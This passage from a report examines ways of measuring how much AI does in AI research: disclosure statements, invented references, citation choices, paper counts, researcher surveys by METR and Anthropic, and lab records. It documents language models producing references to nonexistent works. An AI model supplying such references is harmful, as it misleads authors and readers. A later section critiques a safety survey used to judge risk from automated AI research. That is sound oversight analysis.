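|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statements | a rough minimum for the share of papers with AI help, and the tasks involved | what conferences ask, and whether they punish the answer |
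| Invented references | evidence that some authors used AI without checking its output | better tools and stricter checks |
| Choice of works to cite | no estimate so far | changes in the field and its authors |
| Number of papers | the date of a change in output | growth of the field, or thinner papers |

### What authors disclose

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) checked 65 leading computer-science conferences and found disclosure rules at 35. Most of these rules draw on the policies of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain.

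ICLR required authors who used a language model on a 2026 submission to disclose it. Mohapatra and Pruthi found a disclosure in 64% of 19,525 submissions. At EMNLP 2025, where authors could disclose in a checklist instead of the paper, they found disclosures for 40% of 3,216 accepted papers. These aren't compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the other authors used AI.

Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, so about 10% of all submissions disclosed AI help with code. That figure probably understates actual use, since Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI was writing about 30% of Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024.

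Some disclosures give little information about the project they belong to. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. According to the statement, a language model polished the text and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. This may be true of some of the papers, but the 95 copies aren't independent pieces of evidence.

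Authors also seem more willing to admit some uses than others. Gray cites a small sample of disclosures in which about 80% of authors reported proofreading or editing and 3.5% reported generating text, a ratio of 23 to 1. In a Springer Nature survey, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for drafting, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. A series based on disclosures would therefore probably understate deeper uses, such as drafting, the most.

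Declared AI use can be higher or lower than estimated use. Authors disclosed AI use in 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions, while the detector company Pangram classed 61% of submissions as mostly human-written and found more than 50% AI content in 9%. Both results can be true because a paper with light AI editing is still mostly human-written.

In engineering journals, by contrast, disclosure rates are lower than text-based estimates. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, far below any text-based estimate for those years. The disclosures are concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. If another large publisher began to ask, the share would jump even if researchers' use of AI stayed the same. A useful time series would follow venues whose disclosure question doesn't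 change.

Declarations of AI use are also a poor guide to how common AI-written prose is when admitting to it means rejection. The 2026 position-paper track of NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes to the text, and required authors to state how they had used it. Pangram's detector flagged at least half of the text in 70.5% of submissions, up from 28.5% in 2025. The organisers rejected 22 papers with high scores because the authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration.

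### A conference that asked about every stage

Authors rarely state how much AI did and at which stage, but they did so for Agents4Science 2025. The conference required an AI system to be the main author of each paper, with people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 253 complete submissions, about 64% of them on AI and machine learning.

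The four stages were developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the manuscript. For each stage, the authors chose one of four bands: at least 95% human, 50–95% human, 50–95% AI, or at least 95% AI.

AI did most of every stage in 56.7% of submissions, and at least 95% of every stage in 23.3%. In the other 43%, people did at least half of at least one stage, even though the conference was for AI-led research. People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and AI more to analysis and writing. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI's share of a paper's text will tend to exceed its share of the decisions about what to study.

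Only 14.9% of accepted papers were in the fully AI-driven group, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to have more human involvement. The percentages imply that about 12% of the fully AI-driven submissions were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest. With only 48 accepted papers, chance could explain that difference.

The sample can't show AI's share of AI research, because the conference selected for AI-led work. The answers are also self-reported, the bands are wide, and the authors had no common unit for measuring a "contribution". An author who did half the work might have been tempted to credit the AI with more to suit the conference.

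But the sample could help test other measures. *Science or Slop?* (2026) has already paired 247 of the submissions with similar papers by humans. Running a text detector or a reference check on both groups would show whether either score rises with AI's reported role in the writing, the experiments or neither.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to works that don't exist. An automated check at Agents4Science flagged at least one such reference in 56% of submissions. At ordinary AI conferences, the share is much lower but has risen fast.

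Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They searched databases only for the titles of references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and checked the unmatched ones by hand, so their counts are minimums. The AI-detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of 5,290 papers were affected.

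| Conference | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 275 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 154 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | at least 53 | 1.0% |

Checking by hand is essential. Sakai and colleagues' database search flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 of them contained an invented reference. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects a larger overcount in its own first version, which put the rate of invented references in surveys of language-model research at 17%. A new check using the reference lists in the papers' source files lowered that figure to about 0.14%.

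Even a reference confirmed to be invented doesn't show that AI wrote the paper. In a statement that Fortune (2026) published, NeurIPS gave the example of an author who describes a real work to a language model and asks it to format the reference. Authors also copy references from each other. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same erroneous title in 16 papers.

An invented reference does show that nobody checked it properly, so the rate depends on carelessness as much as on AI use. Write u for the share of papers in which AI supplied references, and c for the share of those papers in which an invented one survives to publication. Ignoring copied errors, the share of papers with an invented reference is

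$$r = u \times c$$

If u triples from 20% to 60% while c falls from 10% to 2%, r falls from 2.0% to 1.2%. Anyone who used r as an index of AI use would report a 40% decline.

There are good reasons to expect c to fall. Tay, a librarian, finds that research tools that retrieve real papers almost never invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that keeping only references that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Conferences have also begun to enforce their rules. ACL removed more than 100 accepted papers from its 2026 conference because they cited nonexistent works, so a count based on the published proceedings would miss them.

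In biomedicine, the share of papers with an invented reference is still rising. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that it rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

In the largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references to real works. They counted only the excess over the failure rate from before language models, because some references had always failed to match due to typing errors or obscure sources. Like the excess-vocabulary method for papers, this gives an overall rate without judging each reference. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv.

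Subfields with more AI-style writing had more invented references, but the correlation was only 0.44, so estimated AI writing accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. AI-style writing spread quickly in early 2023, but invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI tools began to search for literature and generate references around then.

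To estimate the share of references that AI supplied from the 0.39%, we would need to know how often AI invents references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which AI invented 19.9% to 91.4% of references. At those rates, if authors had accepted every suggestion unchecked, AI would have supplied between 0.4% and 2% of arXiv references. But authors catch some invented references, and newer tools invent fewer, so the true share could be many times higher.

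### Which works AI models cite

AI models also choose real references differently from people. For *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers. They gave six models the surrounding sentences and some details of the paper, and asked them to fill each gap with as many real works as the original had cited. All the papers had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't recall the answers.

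The models tended to cite more famous works, with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose. A smaller share of their sentences criticised or contrasted with earlier work (11–17%, compared with 19% for people). The clearest difference was that people cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, while the models did so in at most 1.6%.

Real authors who use AI don't consistently show the same pattern. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors' references before and after the first sign of AI in their abstracts. Relative to non-users, they began citing works 0.38 years newer on average and no more famous. They also became 12% more likely to cite books. But Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references leaned towards prominent authors in their real references too.

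The experiments also disagree. Liu and colleagues' models chose works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did when citing a work to contrast with it, but *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models preferred recent works. The results probably depend on the model, the prompt and whether the model can search. Authors also choose among the suggestions, so the final list reflects both the AI's tendencies and their own.

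No published work appears to turn citation patterns into an estimate of AI's share. In principle, the formula for a telltale word would do it. Suppose that people cite themselves or a collaborator 8% of the time and AI does so 1% of the time. If the observed rate fell to 6.6%, the AI-chosen share of references would be

$$\alpha = \frac{0.08 - 0.066}{0.08 - 0.01} = 0.20$$

But an influx of new researchers, who have few earlier papers of their own to cite, would also lower the rate. Liu and colleagues could trace a connection between the citing and cited authors for only 26.5% of human citations, so the 8% would be uncertain too. A first attempt should include the usual test on papers from before 2022 and estimate α for the AI-led papers at Agents4Science, where it ought to be high.

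### Output per author

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether researchers produce more papers after they start using AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They left the core AI subfields out of the output analysis so that growth in AI research wouldn't distort the result. Their figures therefore aren't estimates for AI researchers.

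The study treated each author as having adopted AI from the date of the first abstract that its text detector flagged. It then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with that of similar authors whose abstracts the detector never flagged. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Authors may already have been growing more productive when they started using AI. The detector also can't identify which author of a joint paper used AI.

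Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, identify a more serious problem with the dating rule. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At p = 10%, the chance is 10% for one paper and 41% for five. First detections therefore tend to fall in productive months. The earlier months, by definition, contain no flagged papers, which makes them less productive than average. If an author's output varies randomly around a constant mean (following a Poisson distribution), expected output in the month before the first flag is only 1 − p times that mean. Later months return to the mean, so output appears to rise by

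$$\frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

At p = 20%, this is a false increase of 25%, even if the flags have nothing to do with AI.

Renault and colleagues then tested the rule on real arXiv data. When they replicated the original analysis, they found an average increase of roughly 43%. Replacing the detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%. Random flags gave 35%, and applying the detector to a period before ChatGPT gave 12%. AI may still have raised output, but the before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that it did. The 36.2% shouldn't go into a time series as a speed-up.

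Even a reliable increase in output wouldn't measure AI's share of the research. Suppose a group publishes ten papers a year, and then thirteen once AI edits its English. Output is up 30%, but people still do all the experiments. If AI ran half the experiments and the group used the time saved to make each paper more thorough, the group would still publish ten. Groups can also raise their paper counts by dividing the same results among more papers.

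### Paper counts without a detector

Contaldi (2026) avoids the dating problem by counting arXiv papers without trying to detect AI. Contaldi fitted a trend to monthly submissions from January 2022 to November 2025 and compared it with submissions over the next ten months. By then, companies had released models that could work on their own for longer. Papers outside computer science were 17% above the trend, and mathematics papers were 27% above it.

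The artificial-intelligence category showed no such break. It had been growing by 47% a year and ended about 5% below its trend, which could be chance. The language-processing category ended 21% below its trend. Over roughly the same period, the traceable AI share of pull requests in public AI projects rose from 3% to 17%. Paper counts therefore did not reflect a large change in how people were doing AI research.

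One possible reason is that AI papers usually need experiments, which take computing time however fast researchers write. Contaldi found the largest increases in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Submissions in theoretical high-energy physics grew by 21.6% in 2026, up from 4.3% the year before, while growth in experimental high-energy physics slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%.

Paper counts can also rise because more people are writing papers. The number of mathematics papers without a computer-science listing doubled between September 2025 and September 2026. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) to more authors, 18% to higher output per author, and the rest to smaller teams.

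Paper counts don't measure how much of the work AI did or how much time it saved. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent working under Contaldi's direction retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in less than four hours. Contaldi estimates that the same work would normally have taken at least a week. The paper counts as one in the arXiv totals, just as it would if Contaldi had done everything by hand.

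Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The limit had no visible effect in its first three weeks, but anyone extending the series should mark the date, because the rule could cause a later slowdown.

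## Surveying researchers and reading labour data

Papers and public code record only the work that researchers publish. A survey can also cover failed experiments, private code and the choice of what to study, whether or not AI left a trace. But its accuracy depends on how well people judge what they would have done without AI.

### Use, task share and speed-up

Suppose a researcher has four ten-hour tasks a week. AI takes over one, which still needs an hour of supervision, so all four now take the researcher 31 hours. AI does 25% of the original work, but if a survey asked what share of working time people spend using AI, this researcher would answer 1/31, or about 3%. Treating that answer as AI's share of the work would understate the share by a factor of about eight.

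More generally, let s be the share of the former work that AI takes over, and c the supervision this work needs, as a fraction of the time it used to take. The same work then takes 1 − s + cs of the original time, so

$$\text{share of hours spent on AI} = \frac{cs}{1-s+cs}, \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-s+cs}$$

In the example, c is 0.1. The table shows what happens as AI takes over more of the four tasks.

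| Tasks AI takes over | AI share of former work | Share of human hours spent on AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3% | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 10 times |

The share of hours can even fall as AI improves. If a better model needs only 15 minutes of supervision for the first task, the share drops from 3.2% to 0.8%, although AI does the same work as before.

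Asking only whether people use AI is easier, but the answer would be yes in every row of the table. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. A series like that stops being informative once nearly everyone uses the tools daily.

Task share is the best topic for the main question. The survey could use a fixed list of about twenty research tasks, such as debugging a training run or choosing the next experiment. Respondents would mark the tasks they worked on in the previous week and rate how much of each one AI did, perhaps on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. To combine the ratings, organisers could weight each task by the hours people spent on it in the first round, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. Fixed weights make the rounds comparable, but they go out of date as research changes. Speed-up should be a separate question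 because the answer depends heavily on the wording.

### Wording the comparison with no AI

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked them to compare working with and without AI in terms of speed (how long their tasks take) and value (how much useful work they produce).

The speed-up from AI can be much larger than the gain in value, because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is 36 hours of ordinary work and 4 hours on the website. Doing it all without AI would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speed-up is 3.9. But the person would never have built the website without AI. If it's worth no more than four hours of ordinary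 work, the week was no more valuable than before.

In a real case of this kind at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. According to Anthropic, the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says they wouldn't have been made otherwise, so counting them as four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate the speed-up.

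The median answer in METR's survey was 3x for speed. For value, it was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on which of three questions METR asked:

- how many months the respondent would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

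METR designed the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. A series that switched from the question with the lowest result to the one with the highest would show a 43% rise even if nobody's work had changed. The organisers should therefore use the same wording throughout.

A reasonable wording would be: "Think of the work you did last week. With the same colleagues and computing power but no AI tools, how many weeks would you have needed to produce work of equal value?" The survey also has to define AI tools, since a researcher who trains language models works with AI all day without necessarily using it as a tool. Before answering, respondents could list their three largest AI-assisted tasks and say whether they would have done each one without AI. This would remind people like the website builder not to count all 120 hours.

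The comparison gets harder every year, because fewer researchers remember working without AI and some have never done it. They could more easily compare today's tools with last year's, and the organisers could multiply the yearly answers together. But multiplying the answers would also compound their errors. If people overstate each year's improvement by 10%, the total is a third too high after three years.

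### Checking answers against experiments

The best-known reason to doubt such answers is METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, in which 16 developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points: a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and measure.

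As with untraceable code, a constant exaggeration would leave the growth rate right, but the exaggeration probably isn't constant. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, and METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the trial and corrected for it. If more researchers hear about the trial, reported gains could fall without any change in how much AI helps.

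METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gains. Another check suggests a substantial benefit, as the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people offered more than their entire estimated salary and because employers receive most of the benefit.

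In August 2025, METR began a follow-up trial with newer tools. It has data on more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. As before, the developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4% (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), so both intervals include zero.

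METR calls these results an unreliable signal because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

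Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine four-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 34.4, or by 39%. If the developer keeps the large task out of the trial, the measured reduction is only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. The bias will also grow as AI improves, because developers will lose more by working without it.

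Time was also hard to measure in the trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. Others produced work of different quality when they used AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation.

METR is considering several other designs, including giving everyone the same fixed tasks, paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments, and assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. The last option would remove developers' reason to hold back individual tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, and the results would be less precise.

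A repeated survey could usefully include a fixed set of research tasks. Each year, a few dozen respondents would do some of the tasks with AI and others without, then estimate how much AI had helped. If they reported a twofold speed-up when the measured one was 1.4, the organisers would know that similar respondents overstate the speed-up by about 43% on tasks of this kind. Repeating the test would show whether the overstatement was changing.

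Records of people's conversations with coding agents provide a check that takes less work. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared this with the time people had spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. This method relies on a model's estimate instead of a person's, and it covers only tasks for which people chose to use the agent. Even the highest figure could correspond to a small overall gain. If AI speeds up tasks that used to take a quarter of someone's time by a factor of 13 and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.75 + 0.25/13), or 1.3x.

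### Whom to ask and how to weight the answers

The organisers need to define the survey's population, such as people who spent at least half of the previous month on AI research and development. No complete list of these people exists, but the organisers could combine lists of people who have published AI papers, contributors to public AI repositories and technical staff at AI companies. Someone on all three lists is more likely to be invited than someone on only one, so that person's answer should count for less.

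Weights also correct for groups that are over-represented among respondents. Suppose 20% of AI researchers work at the leading laboratories, where AI does 60% of their tasks, and the other 80% work elsewhere, where AI does 30%. If half of the respondents come from each group, the unweighted average is 45%. Weighting each group by its share of all researchers gives the correct average, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

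That average gives every researcher equal weight, which may not be what the reader wants. A laboratory with a few hundred researchers and vast computing power can affect AI progress more than thousands of academics. Any weighting by importance would be open to dispute, so the organisers should publish separate series for the leading laboratories, other companies and universities. They should also separate safety researchers from those working on capabilities. Chan and colleagues list staff surveys among the most straightforward ways for companies to compare automation in safety and capabilities research.

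People who don't answer are a bigger problem. About 2% of those METR emailed took part in its survey, even though METR paid most participants. Suppose that 40% of researchers are heavy AI users, and that AI does 60% of heavy users' tasks and 20% of everyone else's. AI's true average share is then 36%. If 4% of heavy users respond but only 1% of the others do, heavy users will make up 73% of respondents, and the survey average will be 49%.

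If heavy AI users are more likely to respond within every group, weighting by employer or seniority won't correct the bias. As a partial check, the organisers can look for AI signatures in the code of every invited researcher who contributes to public repositories, including those who never replied. If 30% of respondents' pull requests carry a signature but only 15% of non-respondents' do, the survey has attracted unusually heavy users, and the organisers can adjust the weights.

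Surveying the same people each time makes changes easier to detect. Suppose AI's share of tasks varies between researchers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and each round has 300 respondents. With different people in each round, the standard error of the change is

$$30 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{300}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

If the same people answer both times and their answers have a correlation of 0.7, it falls to

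$$30 \times \sqrt{\frac{2\,(1-0.7)}{300}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

A three-point rise would then be distinguishable from chance. METR also wants to repeat its survey with the same participants to compare their forecasts with what they later report. In 2026, the median respondent put the current gain in value at 2x and expected 2.5x by March 2027. A fixed group gradually loses members and includes no newcomers, so the organisers should replace part of it in every round.

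The choice of average matters for speed-up estimates because a few people give very high answers. If five researchers answer 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 3.5, the median is 2, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 2.6. METR suggests that a geometric mean might make sense if people's errors are proportional to their answers, but none of these averages measures how much faster the whole field is moving. The median is the safest choice for a series because one extreme answer hardly affects it.

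Survey organisers should decide in advance which responses to discard. METR scored responses for contradictions, such as reporting more years of experience with AI agents than with language models in general, and removed 10 of 359. It recommends a shorter survey, since many participants complained of fatigue. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains from AI less subjectively than the people doing the work.

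### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they said that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Both sets of figures come from the same survey, so the earlier ones depend on respondents' memory.

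Although respondents used Claude heavily, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to it.

They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. If all these percentages refer to output, this new work was 0.59 × 0.27, or 16%, of everything they produced. Someone whose output had risen from 100 to 150 units would then have produced 24 units of new work and 126 of usual work. Almost half of the 50% gain would be work that nobody had thought worth the time before, such as extra dashboards and small tools, though some of it may have been valuable.

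About half the responses came from posts in the company's Slack channels, and the rest from direct messages to 207 people in 20 teams, of whom 31% replied. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. The responses weren't anonymous, so employees may also have been reluctant to criticise the company's main product. An outside organisation that promised anonymity could avoid the second problem.

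In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question referred to the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most of the work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic found the answers plausible overall but expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It also cited METR's research on overestimation.

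The formula from the four-task example gives a rough test of such answers. For a fourfold speed-up, AI must take on 75% of a person's former hours, including meetings, reading and thinking, even if it needs no supervision (c = 0). If it needs an hour of supervision for every ten hours it takes on, the share rises to 83%. Someone who still spends 30% of the original hours on things that AI doesn't shorten can't speed up by more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times. A survey could ask respondents for both the speed-up and the share of hours AI has taken on, and show them any contradiction before they submit.

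In a METR note, Kwa (2026) inferred a more than twofold gain from Anthropic's merged code. This estimate can't confirm the fourfold figure, because Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

By October, the reported gains were larger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff, voting with emoji, said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it isn't comparable with METR's estimate that the pace of model progress had doubled.

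| Period | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | productivity gain from Claude | 1.2x on average |
| August 2025 | the same 132 people | productivity gain from Claude | 1.5x on average |
| March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | output compared with no AI | about 4x (median) |
| October 2026 | staff who voted in Slack polls | speed at their own work | about 12x on average |

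These figures shouldn't be treated as a single series, because the respondents, questions and averages all changed. The direction is believable, since the models improved greatly over the period, but the tenfold increase from the first row to the last is not.

### When a survey decides whether a model is safe

In February 2026, Anthropic used a much smaller survey, of 16 employees, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't close to automating AI research. It relied mainly on their answers because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the answers were too weak to establish that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

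The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, even though a company would want to treat these risks very differently.

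Five of the 16 originally chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026), in the summary of its original review, objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

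Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can move the result in only one direction, because someone who misunderstood the question and ticked "Unlikely" never gets a chance to correct their answer. An organiser who wants to check how people understood a question should contact a random sample of all respondents and publish the results from before and after the follow-up.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The introduction described the survey to employees as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. Even if the 16 people were a random selection of staff, five of them choosing a higher option would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff doing so.

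METR asked Anthropic to:

- add an option such as "very unlikely", with a probability below 1%, or let people enter any percentage
- word the survey neutrally
- survey more people, and state what access they had to the model and for how long
- report other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research

METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests showed no such ability, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

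METR also criticised the choice of threshold, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. If AI took over 80% of every researcher's work, with an hour of supervision for every ten hours replaced, the formula would give a speed-up of 3.6. All 16 employees could still truthfully say that AI couldn't replace a junior colleague. A survey meant to detect acceleration should therefore cover the share of work AI does as well as whether it can replace someone.

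### Time tracking and headcount

Time-tracking software avoids relying on people's memory. It could show researchers moving from writing code to checking it, a shift that Chan and colleagues expect as AI does more. But it records only human hours. In the four-task example, the log would show coding falling from ten hours to one whether AI or a colleague had taken over the task. The log would be more useful if it also recorded which tasks the team completed and who or what did them. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop the software and that, where privacy is a concern, companies share the figures only with auditors or government officials.

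Headcount is easier to obtain, but a change in it is hard to interpret. AI could lead a laboratory to hire fewer researchers because it does some of their work, or to hire more because each researcher can run more experiments and is worth more to the company. A rising headcount therefore doesn't show that automation is low.

Headcount is still needed to interpret other measures. If a laboratory's progress doubles while its research staff grows by half, progress per researcher rises only 1.33-fold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined staffing data among other records at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's acceleration, whereas METR attributed most of it to AI. An outsider who saw only the faster progress couldn't tell which was right.

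Counting a laboratory's researchers from outside is also imprecise. Professional networking sites omit some employees and still list others who have left. Some AI companies call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", so a job title may not distinguish a researcher from an engineer who maintains a product.

### Job postings and official statistics

Job postings appear sooner than most employment statistics, and they describe the work. They could show a laboratory advertising fewer junior coding jobs and more jobs supervising agents or checking their output. That would be modest evidence of automation, and stronger evidence if several laboratories made the same change at the same time.

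The number of postings is much less useful because it depends on the growth of the staff, not its size. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers wants to add 200 in a year and replace the 100 who leave, so it posts 300 jobs. The next year it has 1,200 researchers, wants to add 100 and must replace 120, so it posts 220. Postings fall by 27% although the staff is still growing, and AI may have played no part in the fall. Real counts are even less reliable, because one advertisement can lead to many hires, and laboratories recruit some people without advertising.

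Official employment statistics cover far more people than surveys of researchers, but they rarely separate AI research from other computing work. Suppose an occupational category has 100,000 workers, 5,000 of them at AI laboratories. If AI allowed the laboratories to cut a fifth of these jobs, employment in the category would fall by only 1%, which normal hiring elsewhere could easily offset. The statistics also wouldn't show what work the remaining 4,000 people do.

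Business surveys such as the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey ask companies whether they have recently used AI. The answers are useful for tracking adoption across the economy, but an AI laboratory would answer yes every time, whether AI did 5% or 95% of its research. The published results also combine each laboratory with many other companies.

A statistics office could instead send a short additional questionnaire to the companies that train the largest models. It could ask every quarter, using the same definitions, for research headcount by role, hours by type of task, and spending on wages and computing power. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop such confidential reporting for some of their metrics, possibly publishing only industry totals. Because there are so few of these companies, even a total could reveal much about the largest one, so the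 office might have to publish it late or as a range.

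## Checking public estimates against the laboratories' own records

AI companies already hold much of the data that a questionnaire would collect from them. Their systems can record which agent wrote a piece of code, how long the agent ran and whether a person had to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures in 2026. The figures cover work that can't be found in public papers and repositories, but the companies chose what to count and release.

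### What the public record leaves out

The leading companies publish only a small part of the training code, failed experiments and internal analyses that go into their best models, because rivals could use them. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions to the October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Epoch AI divides research tasks into six categories, two of which, Build and Communicate, produce most of the code and text that outsiders can count. An agent that watches a training run overnight or repairs a broken cluster usually leaves nothing public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorted the output of the company's coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical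 help and in monitoring runs. Those increases would not show up in public code even if every AI-written commit were labeled as such.

Company records could show how much the public methods miss. Suppose a laboratory's tool logs show that agents worked on 800 of 1,000 pull requests, and the usual search for AI signatures finds 320 of those 800, a recall of 40%. If the search had the same recall in public AI projects, their 16.8% traceable share would correspond to a true share of 0.168/0.4, or 42%.

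Recall measured on a laboratory's own code may not carry over to public projects, which may use different tools and settings. The best test would use code that laboratory staff contribute to public repositories, because the private log and the public signature would then cover the same work. For text, a laboratory could run a detector on its own papers and compare the scores with its records of how people drafted them.

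### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

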